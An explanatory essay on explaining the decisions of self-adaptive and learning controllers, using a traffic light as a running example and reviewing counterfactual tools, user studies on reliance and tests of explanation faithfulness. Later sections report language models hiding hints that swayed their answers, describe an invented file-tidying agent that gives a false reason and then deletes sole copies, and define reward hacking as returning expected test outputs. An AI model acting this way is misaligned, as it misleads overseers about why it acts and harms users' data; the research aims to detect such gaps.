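The rules of Organic Traffic Control are fairly easy to read. Many newer controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. If the controller stores what it has learned in a neural network, there are no rules to look up. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that explains such controllers with counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For the traffic light, a counterfactual might be that the green would have stayed at 40 seconds if the main road had carried 700 vehicles an hour instead of 900.

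They tested the library on a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The controller receives 38 values, such as the number of bikes at each of five stations and the type of day, and moves up to ten bikes at a time from one station to another. Its reward is:

R = −100 × (shortage of bikes) − 0.01 × (number of bikes moved)

In the formula, one missing bike counts as much as moving 10,000 bikes, so the controller should move bikes whenever that is likely to prevent a shortage. This makes the general aim clear, but it doesn't explain why the controller has just moved six bikes from one particular station to another.

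The library contains four methods: GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER. GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded situations and actions how to turn a situation in which the controller takes one action into a realistic one in which it takes another. The RACCER versions instead try sequences of actions in the controller's environment, usually a simulator, to find situations that the system could reach in a few steps, with high certainty and without departing far from the controller's normal behaviour. The researchers tested all four methods on 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

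| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Time per explanation | Plausible results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GANterfactual-RL | Recorded data and about 16 hours of training | In what similar situation would the controller act differently? | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | A simulator | Which situation within reach would change the decision? | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | A simulator | What could change from now on to produce a different decision? | 35 seconds | 100% |
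| RACCER-Rewind | A simulator and the recent history | What would have had to be different in the past? | 71 seconds | 100% |

Each method found a counterfactual in 99% of the situations. The implausible ones broke simple physical limits, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. GANterfactual-RL makes such errors because it ignores how the parts of a situation affect each other, while the RACCER methods only search situations that can occur in the simulator. The slowness of the RACCER methods would be a problem for someone who has to decide within the next minute whether to overrule the controller, but hardly for an engineer investigating yesterday's jam.

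Plausible counterfactuals can still be hard to understand. Those from GANterfactual-RL differed from the real situation in 69% of the values on average, or about 26 of the 38. RACCER-HTS changed 31%, or about 12, which is still a lot for a person to compare. The test also counted any different action as a success, so a situation where the controller would have moved seven bikes instead of six could pass as an explanation. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations help people.

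It is also debatable whether a counterfactual meets the review's definition. It shows the engineer which change in the facts would have changed the action, but not why the network would have acted differently.

### Putting internal data into words

Most of these methods produce output that still has to be put into words, such as a path through a tree, a query result or a list of changed values. Early systems did this by filling in sentence templates. Large language models can phrase almost any such output, and some researchers also use them to interpret it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work. One group had a language model explain the behaviour of a simple feedback controller, the kind that keeps a machine at a set temperature or speed, from the controller's settings and errors. Others used language models to describe what program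 code does or what a system's log shows.

The work on logs shows that a language model can be poor at finding anomalies yet write explanations that experts rate highly. The model scored only 0.412 for detection on the F1 measure, which is 1 when a detector finds every anomaly and raises no false alarms. Yet six experts, each with more than ten years of experience, rated the usefulness and readability of its explanations at 4.42 out of 5 on average. Such a model could mislead its users. For example, a traffic engineer might get a clear explanation of why a detector is faulty when the detector is working and the fault lies elsewhere.

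Li and colleagues think the explanation of code and decision models is at an early stage. Descriptions of code usually cover what a program could do in general, not what it did at ten past five. They recommend giving the language model more context from the running system, such as intermediate results. For the longer green, that context would include the counts, the competing signal plans and their predicted delays. The language model would then only have to phrase a reason that other software had already established, which is much easier than finding one. An engineer could also check the sentence against the data.

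### Six levels of self-explainability

Beyer and colleagues arrange what a system can do on a scale, modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No explainability | It gives no explanation that meets the definition |
| 1 | Explainability | An explanation exists and people can access it at runtime |
| 2 | Self-explainability | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it without a request |
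| 3 | Target-specific | It adapts explanations to different groups, such as users, developers or other systems |
| 4 | Adaptable | It improves its explanations or answers follow-up questions about them |
| 5 | Full | It explains all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group |

No implemented system exceeded level 2. Of the 24 approaches that met the definition, the review places five working ones at level 2, including Houzé's smart home, Ziesche's model car and Kridalukmana's self-driving car. Eight are at level 1, and the other eleven are concepts that their inventors have at most partly built. The review's text names MAB-EX as the only concept to reach level 4, but its table of studies puts MAB-EX at level 3 and a design by Drechsler and colleagues at level 4. Neither has been fully built, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

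The review covers papers up to April 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 version of the bike-sharing work. That library would be hard to place on the scale because it answers hypothetical questions, a level 5 ability, but only when asked, which would normally keep a system at level 1. The scale has the same weakness as the single scale of automation. It combines things that designers can choose separately, such as when a system gives an explanation, who receives it, whether follow-up questions are possible and how much of the system's behaviour it covers.

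Level 2 may not always be better than level 1. Tomforde and colleagues originally asked only for a system that gives its reasons "upon request", which may be enough for an engineer with a question. Unrequested explanations help when people haven't noticed a problem, but too many of them can hide the important ones. The review warns of this and calls for research on timing.

### No common test

It is hard to tell which of these methods works best, because researchers evaluate explanations in different ways. Beyer and colleagues found no official standard and no set of measures that most researchers use. Some researchers measure readability or completeness, others accuracy, and others how closely an explanation matches the system's behaviour. Researchers often prefer scores that a computer can calculate, since tests with people are slow and expensive. In a typical test with people, participants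 do a task with and without explanations, and the researchers compare their speed or accuracy, or ask them whether the explanations helped.

None of the 24 self-explaining approaches included a robustness test, which would check whether small, irrelevant changes in a situation change the explanation. This is a serious omission for systems that keep changing. If an engineer gets one reason for the long green light on Monday and another on Tuesday, in almost identical traffic, they can't tell whether the light's behaviour has changed or only the explanation.

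Shared test environments would let researchers compare explanation methods under the same conditions. *V-SHiNE* (2026) provides a virtual smart home for evaluating explanations. A similar environment for traffic lights could include a known fault, such as a detector that counts lorries twice, so that researchers could test which methods help an engineer find it.

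## Do explanations help people understand and correct the system?

Suppose the traffic engineer asks why the main road's green light now lasts 55 seconds instead of 40, and gets a clear answer. The engineer may feel better informed, and may be able to predict what the light will do when traffic changes again. They may rely on the light more selectively, accepting its sound plans and rejecting those based on a faulty detector's data. They may also improve the signals, for example by changing the system's goal. Any of these effects can occur without the others, yet researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another. User control depends mainly on selective reliance and correction, since an engineer who feels informed may still leave a bad plan running.

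Most of the experiments also study a simpler setup than a traffic light, in which an AI system gives a person a recommendation about one case and the person decides whether to follow it.

### What explanations add on average

Explanations add little to the accuracy of decisions people make with an AI system's help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments in which people classified cases with or without help from an AI system. It measured the effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

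Most of the benefit of an AI prediction with an explanation comes from the prediction itself. People who received both did clearly better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the prediction alone (g = 0.09). If scores in the last two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outperform a randomly chosen person with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

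The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each experiment for weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores for the importance of each input had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. A list of important inputs may be enough for a quick classification, while a hypothetical case may be more useful to someone exploring how a system works.

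*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses 74 studies from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues and offers a more hopeful reading. The review had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues looked at whether participants had received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each case.

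| Studies with explanations | Team compared with the better of person or AI alone (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The negative figure compares the team with the stronger partner working alone, not with the same team without explanations, so it does not show that explanations harmed anyone. The contrast between the rows makes sense because feedback lets people learn whether the kinds of reasons given in explanations tend to accompany correct predictions. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

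This is still tentative. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways, although the pattern persisted when Berger and colleagues accounted for the characteristics that Vaccaro's team considered.

### Feeling informed

Explanations seem to be associated with greater trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result reflects people's feelings more than their knowledge.

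Users' trust in a system also depends on things other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe an app in Vienna that estimated its users' carbon footprints. The users appreciated a detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the app mainly because they believed that researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

High ratings are also a poor guide to performance. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared common ways of evaluating explanations and found that people's trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed with the system's help. Results from an easier test, in which people used the explanation to guess what the AI would decide, did not predict results on real decisions either. High ratings, such as those experts gave a language model's explanations of log anomalies, therefore show that explanations seem readable and useful, but not that they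 would help an operator find a fault sooner.

### Predicting what the system will do

To predict what a system will do, people have to learn how its behaviour depends on the situation. They can ask for this information in several ways.

| Question | Example at the intersection | What a useful answer contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What? | What is the light doing now? | The current plan and goal |
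| Why? | Why does the main road have 55 seconds of green? | The facts and the rule that led to the plan |
| Why not? | Why doesn't it still have 40? | The reason the expected plan lost |
| What if? | What would happen with 700 vehicles an hour? | The light's response to a situation the engineer describes |
| How to? | What would bring back the 40 seconds? | A change in the traffic or the goal that would have that effect |

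An answer to "why not?" is a contrastive explanation, because it compares what happened with something else that could have happened. Many plain "why" questions also imply a contrast. An engineer who asks why the green light lasts 55 seconds probably wants to know why it no longer lasts 40, so an accurate explanation of why the light isn't red wouldn't help.

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared different kinds of explanation for context-aware systems, which act on what their sensors detect about a user or a place. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour, some with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood it. Those who were told why the system acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Participants who were told why it had not done something else understood it less well than those given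 "why" explanations, but still performed adequately.

This is direct evidence that explanations can teach people how a system works, but the rules of the system that participants learned stayed the same. If the rules change every week, as they may in Organic Traffic Control, someone who understood them perfectly could make confident mistakes a week later.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that situation. It uses a simulated web application that can add or remove servers as demand changes and adjust a "dimmer", which determines how many of its responses include optional content. The controller has to balance user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, and it learns while the application runs.

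The explanation tool XRL-DINE splits the controller's reward into one part for each goal and trains a separate learner on each part. A dashboard shows which goal contributed most to a decision and which action each learner would have chosen. In one episode, the controller turned the dimmer down when requests increased, while the revenue learner would have added servers. An engineer can see that the controller gave up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low, and can decide whether the company wants that.

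The researchers asked 54 software engineers to complete eight multiple-choice tasks with the dashboard. These included working out why the application was in a particular state, how certain the controller had been, and which goal an alternative action would have served. The engineers did not see the reward formula, so they had to infer the goals' influence from the dashboard alone.

This first study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argued that a comparison would have been unfair because engineers without the tool could only have guessed. That is a weak reason, because those guesses would have provided the baseline needed to interpret the other group's score. In the journal version, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) divided 73 engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it. They also recorded the engineers' confidence separately from their answers, so how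 informed the engineers felt can be compared with whether they were right. The engineers did not have to repair a badly chosen reward in either study, although the tool was built for that purpose.

Explanations can also teach people the wrong thing. In an experiment with 160 participants, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested the effect of pairing correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations and knew less about how to do the task afterwards, without the AI's help. The incorrect explanations also lowered performance while participants worked with the AI.

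For example, if the traffic light's explanation wrongly gave rain as the reason for a long green, the plan might still work well, so nothing would prompt the engineer to doubt the explanation. Checking the quality of the system's decisions would not reveal the error.

### Relying on the system only when it is right

Earlier studies of AI advice often found that explanations improved decisions. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in the studies reporting improvements, the AI was more accurate than both the people and the combined team, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

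An explanation can change people's accuracy without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. Suppose it makes people follow the AI in an extra 10% of cases, regardless of whether the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.1 × (90 − 70), or 2 percentage points. If both are right 80% of the time, nothing changes. If the AI is right less often than people are, their accuracy falls.

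Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI's recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

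Language models now write much more fluent explanations than earlier systems did, but the results look similar. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of a prediction were. On average, the explanations made people rely more on the AI without improving their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more.

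Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. They argued that people decide fairly sensibly whether checking the AI is worth the effort. In five studies with 731 participants, people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong answer. The researchers varied how hard the mazes and explanations were and how much they paid for correct answers, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Over-reliance fell when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

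This helps reconcile the results. An explanation of why a review is positive may take as long to assess as the review itself, so the reader gains little from it except another reason to agree. By contrast, people can quickly check whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall. At the intersection, the engineer can't easily check the explanation "Traffic on the main road has risen to 900 vehicles an hour." If the display adds that only 610 of them were counted at the next intersection, and that no side road lies between the two, the engineer can quickly see that something is wrong.

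Designers can also make people think before they agree with a system. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user. Its experiments, with 474 participants in total, compared partial, full and no explanations as people looked for shortest paths or corrected a text. Such a method deliberately demands effort, so it is better suited to decisions that aren't urgent.

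To rely on a system well, people need to know their own limits as well as the system's. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. In most studies of reliance, people instead receive explanations of individual predictions. An engineer could receive a similar overall briefing on what the traffic controller does well and badly before taking over a shift.

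*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in a setting closer to adaptive systems, where operators had to keep a changing process under control. To evaluate such support, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both whether people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel.

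### Changing what the system does

An explanation is most useful for control if the user can edit it. In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested this idea, which they called explanatory debugging, on a program that sorted messages about ice hockey and baseball into two folders. For each message, the program showed which words had influenced its choice of folder and how strongly. If it put too much weight on a word that appears in messages about both sports, the user could lower that weight, and the program immediately re-sorted the messages. Users could also add words that the program had not used.

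Seventy-seven participants used either a program with editable explanations or a conventional one that they could correct only by labelling more messages. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

The result depends largely on the kind of program. Its classifier treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, so the displayed weights are the ones it actually uses, and changing one has a fairly predictable effect. The rules in a traffic light's memory might allow similar corrections. An engineer who reads that a long green depends on the count from a particular detector could tell the controller to ignore that detector until it is repaired. A neural network has no single weight for "trust this detector", so an editable explanation would need some other way to turn the user's correction into a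 change in behaviour.

A system can work correctly and still balance its goals differently from how the user would. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents explanations for this case. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in an office building. The robot has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas, and the best route for one goal may be bad for another.

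The robot first computes the best route under its own priorities. For each goal, it then looks for another route that would do noticeably better on that goal and still be a sensible compromise overall. The explanation describes what the user would gain and lose by switching. For instance, the robot could arrive five minutes earlier, but the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4, so it rejected that trade-off. If no route would do better on a goal, the robot reports that its plan is already the best possible for that goal.

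In the experiment, each participant received a list of prices to use as their preferences, such as one dollar for every second of travel. They then judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. All participants saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 also saw the contrastive explanations. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities from the participant's.

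With explanations, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high. Odds are the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The study's statistical model implies roughly the following chances of a correct judgement for a typical participant and question.

| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
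| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did worse than a coin toss when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, which is when they most needed to notice the difference. They were about as confident then as when the priorities matched, so a user in this position would let the robot carry on and see no reason to ask a question.

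The effect is much larger than the averages for AI advice, and the work of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests a reason. Participants without explanations had to find a better route on the map, while those with explanations could compare the routes' prices on the screen. But participants were given prices to apply, and a real user may not know how many minutes a collision is worth. Participants also only judged the plan, and didn't have to change the robot's priorities or find out whether such a change would spoil its next delivery.

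Explanations may also help people find faults that they could then correct. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compares a new explanation system for reinforcement learning with an earlier method. Developers using the new system found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations in the software they were examining. End users' scores on tests of whether they could act on what they had learned rose by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in a strategy game. These percentages are rough because the study had only 14 participants, but it is one of the few to test what people can do with an explanation of an autonomous controller.

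### When an explanation is worth the delay

Even a useful explanation takes time to produce and read. In 2020 Nianyu Li, Javier Cámara, David Garlan and Bradley Schmerl accounted for this time in the planning of an adaptive system. They describe an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator's decision, and the delay and effort it involves. The system treats explaining as a possible action and calculates whether a plan that includes the explanation has a higher expected value than one that doesn't.

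One example is a news website that may be under attack from a flood of fake requests. The software decides how to respond, and an operator watches and can intervene. An explanation may help the operator tell an attack from a surge of real readers, but the site may slow down for everyone while the operator reads it.

For a single decision, the main trade-off comes down to a short formula:

value of explaining = q × (c₁ − c₀) × L − D

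Here q is the probability that the system's decision is bad, and L is the loss if nobody stops it. The operator stops a bad decision with probability c₀ without an explanation and c₁ with one. D is the loss from the delay and effort. The formula leaves out good decisions that the operator wrongly overrules.

Suppose a bad traffic-signal plan causes 100 vehicle-hours of delay, and an explanation raises the engineer's chance of stopping it from 30% to 70%. Reading the explanation while the old plan keeps running does as much harm as 5 vehicle-hours of delay. If 5% of new plans are bad, the explanation prevents 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 vehicle-hours on average, so the system should switch plans without explaining the change. If two neighbouring detectors give conflicting readings and the probability of a bad plan rises to 50%, the explanation prevents 20 vehicle-hours on average, well above the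 5 lost by reading it, so the system should explain the plan first.

The same explanation can therefore be a nuisance on most days and essential on a few. Its value also depends on c₁ being higher than c₀, which the research on reliance does not justify assuming. If the explanation only makes the engineer more inclined to agree, so that the chance of stopping a bad plan falls from 30% to 20%, it causes an average loss of 5 vehicle-hours when half the plans are bad, not counting the delay.

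Some explanations can wait until after the action. A traffic light could change at once and store the reason for anyone who asks. This removes most of the delay, but people lose the chance to prevent the first few minutes of a jam. Beyer and colleagues note that some time-critical systems may need to be able to explain themselves continuously, while others need only occasional explanations. The speed of the explanation method also matters. At an intersection with one-minute cycles, the light could complete three cycles before the slowest method that Gajcin and colleagues tested produced a counterfactual.

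The system also has to recognise which decisions to explain, which MAB-EX does in its analysis step. Metzger and colleagues' dashboard highlights moments when the controller was uncertain or when its expected reward reached a high or low point, and engineers can set the thresholds. Over 62,000 time steps, adjusting the uncertainty threshold changed the share of decisions flagged from almost none to all of them. The researchers used the number of flagged items as a rough indicator of mental load. An engineer looking for a fault probably needs a different setting from one monitoring a whole city.

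A system could instead learn from experience when to help. According to Harvard's engineering school, a team led by Zana Buçinca used reinforcement learning to decide, at each moment, how and how much to assist a person. In online experiments with more than 1,000 participants, this improved the joint performance of people and AI more than any other kind of support in current use. Such learning needs many decisions with known outcomes. A traffic authority has data on many ordinary mornings but few undetected sensor faults, so its system may learn least about these faults, where its explanations matter most.

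### From single recommendations to systems that keep changing

The strongest evidence concerns trust and decision accuracy, the outcomes that matter least for control. Dozens of studies link explanations to trust, and dozens more show that explanations add little to the accuracy of decisions when people already have the AI's prediction. Controlled experiments also support the claim that explanations help people understand a system, though mostly for systems with fixed rules. The evidence on correction looks promising but consists of a few small studies, including one of a message sorter and another in which participants judged a robot's plans without changing them. Haag's review could not fill these gaps because it excluded experiments in which people predicted what the AI would do or received explanations only after the task.

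Applying the results on single recommendations to adaptive systems is risky because the settings differ. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis consisted of one session of about 30 decisions, without practice or feedback. A traffic engineer may supervise the same network for years. The engineer therefore has much more time to learn which explanations to trust, but that knowledge can become outdated whenever the controller learns something new. A participant in an advice study also knows that there is a decision to make, whereas the traffic controller has usually acted already, so the engineer must first notice that there is something to question.

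Feedback could make explanations more useful at the intersection than in a typical study, because the light measures the delay a few cycles after each change. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. However, traffic data are less informative than a correct answer, because they show how long drivers waited under the new plan but not how long they would have waited under the old one. A plan can look bad simply because of traffic from a football match that has just ended.

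Results that depend on how much effort people put into checking explanations are the most likely to carry over to adaptive systems. An engineer watching forty intersections has at least as much reason as a paid participant to accept a fluent explanation without checking it, and would benefit at least as much from one that is easy to check. Results that depend on people learning how reliable a particular AI is are less likely to hold when that AI changes. Researchers could test this by having people supervise an adaptive traffic controller for several weeks, introducing a faulty detector without warning, and measuring how long people with and without explanations take to notice the fault, correct it and get traffic moving again.

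## Does the explanation report what really drove the behaviour?

A false reason is harder to catch than a false fact, because every fact in it may be true. An engineer can catch a false count of 900 vehicles by comparing it with the 610 counted at the next intersection. But suppose the traffic light's explanation for its 55-second green is heavier traffic on the main road. Traffic did rise, and a longer green suits heavy traffic. Perhaps, though, the light changed its plan because a neighbouring intersection sent a request, and would have done the same at 600 vehicles an hour. An engineer who wants the old plan back would then investigate the traffic instead of the request.

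A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the behaviour. Readers can't judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation is, because they compare the explanation with what they know about traffic, which tells them little about what happened inside the controller.

A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete. Beyer and colleagues point out that all explanations are "wrong" in a sense, because they are useful only if they simplify. A complete explanation would report everything the system did. An omission becomes a problem when the missing information would have changed the reader's decision.

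### Where the gap opens

Some systems build an explanation from a record of the decision process. This is usually the safest source, because the software reports the rule and the numbers it used, but the record may be incomplete. For example, a traffic light might choose its plans from its own vehicle counts, while a recorder stores those counts and the rule applied. At first the explanations are faithful, and an engineer can predict the light's plans from them. Then the light learns to use requests from neighbouring lights as well. If nobody extends the recorder to store those requests, the explanations still list only the counts, and the engineer can't see why the same counts now lead to a different plan.

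When the controller is unreadable, engineers can fit a simpler model to its behaviour and use that model as the explanation. The simpler model may match the behaviour without using the same criteria. In another invented example, a traffic-light controller ignores the clock and picks the plan with the lowest predicted delay. A log covers 1,000 cycles of the light, 400 of them in rush hours. The light gave a long green in 380 of the rush-hour cycles and 20 of the other 600. A simpler model with the rule "long green in rush hours" would be right in 380 + 580 = 960 cycles, or 96%.

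The controller then learns that better coordination with its neighbour clears most rush-hour traffic without a long green. It now uses the long green in only 100 of 400 rush-hour cycles and in 20 of the 600 other cycles. The fitted rule is right in 680 of the 1,000 cycles, whereas someone with no explanation who always guessed "usual green" would be right in 880. Refitting the rule would restore its accuracy, but the engineer still wouldn't learn that predicted delay drove the decisions all along.

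A language model can also compose an explanation afterwards, and may give a likely reason for the behaviour without access to the real one. Suppose an AI agent that tidies folders deletes files with "old" in their names. When the user asks why, it says that it removes duplicates. For months this fits every deletion, because all the files called "old" happen to be duplicates. Then the user complains about clutter, and the agent revises its notes on what to delete to include files called "archive". Some of these are the only copies, which a user who believed the explanation would have thought safe.

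### Changing one thing at a time

Past behaviour can't show whether a system follows the rule "long green in rush hours" or "long green when it reduces delay" if the two rules nearly always lead to the same behaviour. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing a factor that the explanation names, or one that it omits, while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For an explanation that names only traffic on the main road, the results would mean the following.

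| Change | The light changes its plan | The light keeps its plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main-road traffic falls from 900 to 700, other conditions stay the same | The named factor mattered | The named factor was unnecessary, or another cause was sufficient by itself |
| The neighbour withdraws its request, traffic stays at 900 | The explanation omitted something that mattered | No evidence that this omission mattered |

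The test is more complicated when there is a second sufficient cause. If heavy traffic and the neighbour's request would each have led to the long green light, removing either one alone changes nothing, although both are good reasons. The tester also has to remove them together. An explanation could omit any number of factors, so it can pass every test that someone thought of and still leave out the cause.

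A controller that learns during the test also complicates the result, because a change in its behaviour may come from the learning rather than the altered factor. Engineers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy in a simulator, but the result applies only to that copy, so they need to repeat the test when the controller has changed substantially.

### Hints that change a language model's answer

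Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as it continues writing, so the text can be part of the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model can also reach its answer through internal calculations that never appear in the text.

Researchers test how often the reasoning omits an influence by adding one themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

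Five of the six hints were text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which Young used them. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer, and Young left it out of the comparison.

Young also used a second judging method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. By this method, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 82.6% of cases.

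| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, by the second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question labels this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
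| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest figure in the phrase-search column and the second-lowest in the Sonnet column. The phrase search counted any reasoning that contained words like "the professor believes", whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the conclusion depended on the hint. The models apparently often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as their reason. Young's conclusion that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking therefore depends on the judging method.

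The differences between models are larger. By Sonnet's count, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. So a user can't assume that a result for one agent applies to another, or to the same agent after its developer replaces the underlying model.

Users often read only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked the models to select one answer and not to justify it, which may be a simpler explanation. Either way, someone reading only the answers would have missed most of the influences mentioned in the reasoning.

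### Omission or falsehood?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue against judging faithfulness by hint tests alone. A network's calculations run in parallel across millions of numbers, and a short text can't include all of them. Reasoning that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but still report other factors that influenced the answer.

The researchers first repeated the usual test on three fairly small models. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that omitted the hint. In one, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had contributed nothing to it. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%.

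They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Two differences in the probability of the hinted answer separate the routes:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and its original reasoning. Adding the hint to the question but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Using the plain question with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint gives 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

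For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero in every combination of the three models and three sets of questions. So the reasoning at least partly shaped the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. When a tag gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

In a third experiment, the researchers generated 128 responses per question and estimated how likely at least one of k responses was to mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, this probability was close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the two other models. For hints in tags or visual markers, more responses hardly raised the probability for these small models.

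This is weaker evidence for users than it looks. If each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. But a user who reads only one response will see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The experiment also relied on another language model to detect mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The three-dots test results held when the researchers kept only the reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

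Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But to a user who wants to correct the system, the omission can matter as much as false reasoning would. If a neighbour's request leads a traffic light system to look for arguments for a long green, those arguments may really influence its decision. An engineer who refutes one of them will soon face another, because the request is still driving the search.

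### A penalty that reached the reasoning

How developers train a system can also cause its explanations to lose information. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task properly, for example by recognising the test cases and returning the expected results without calculating them.

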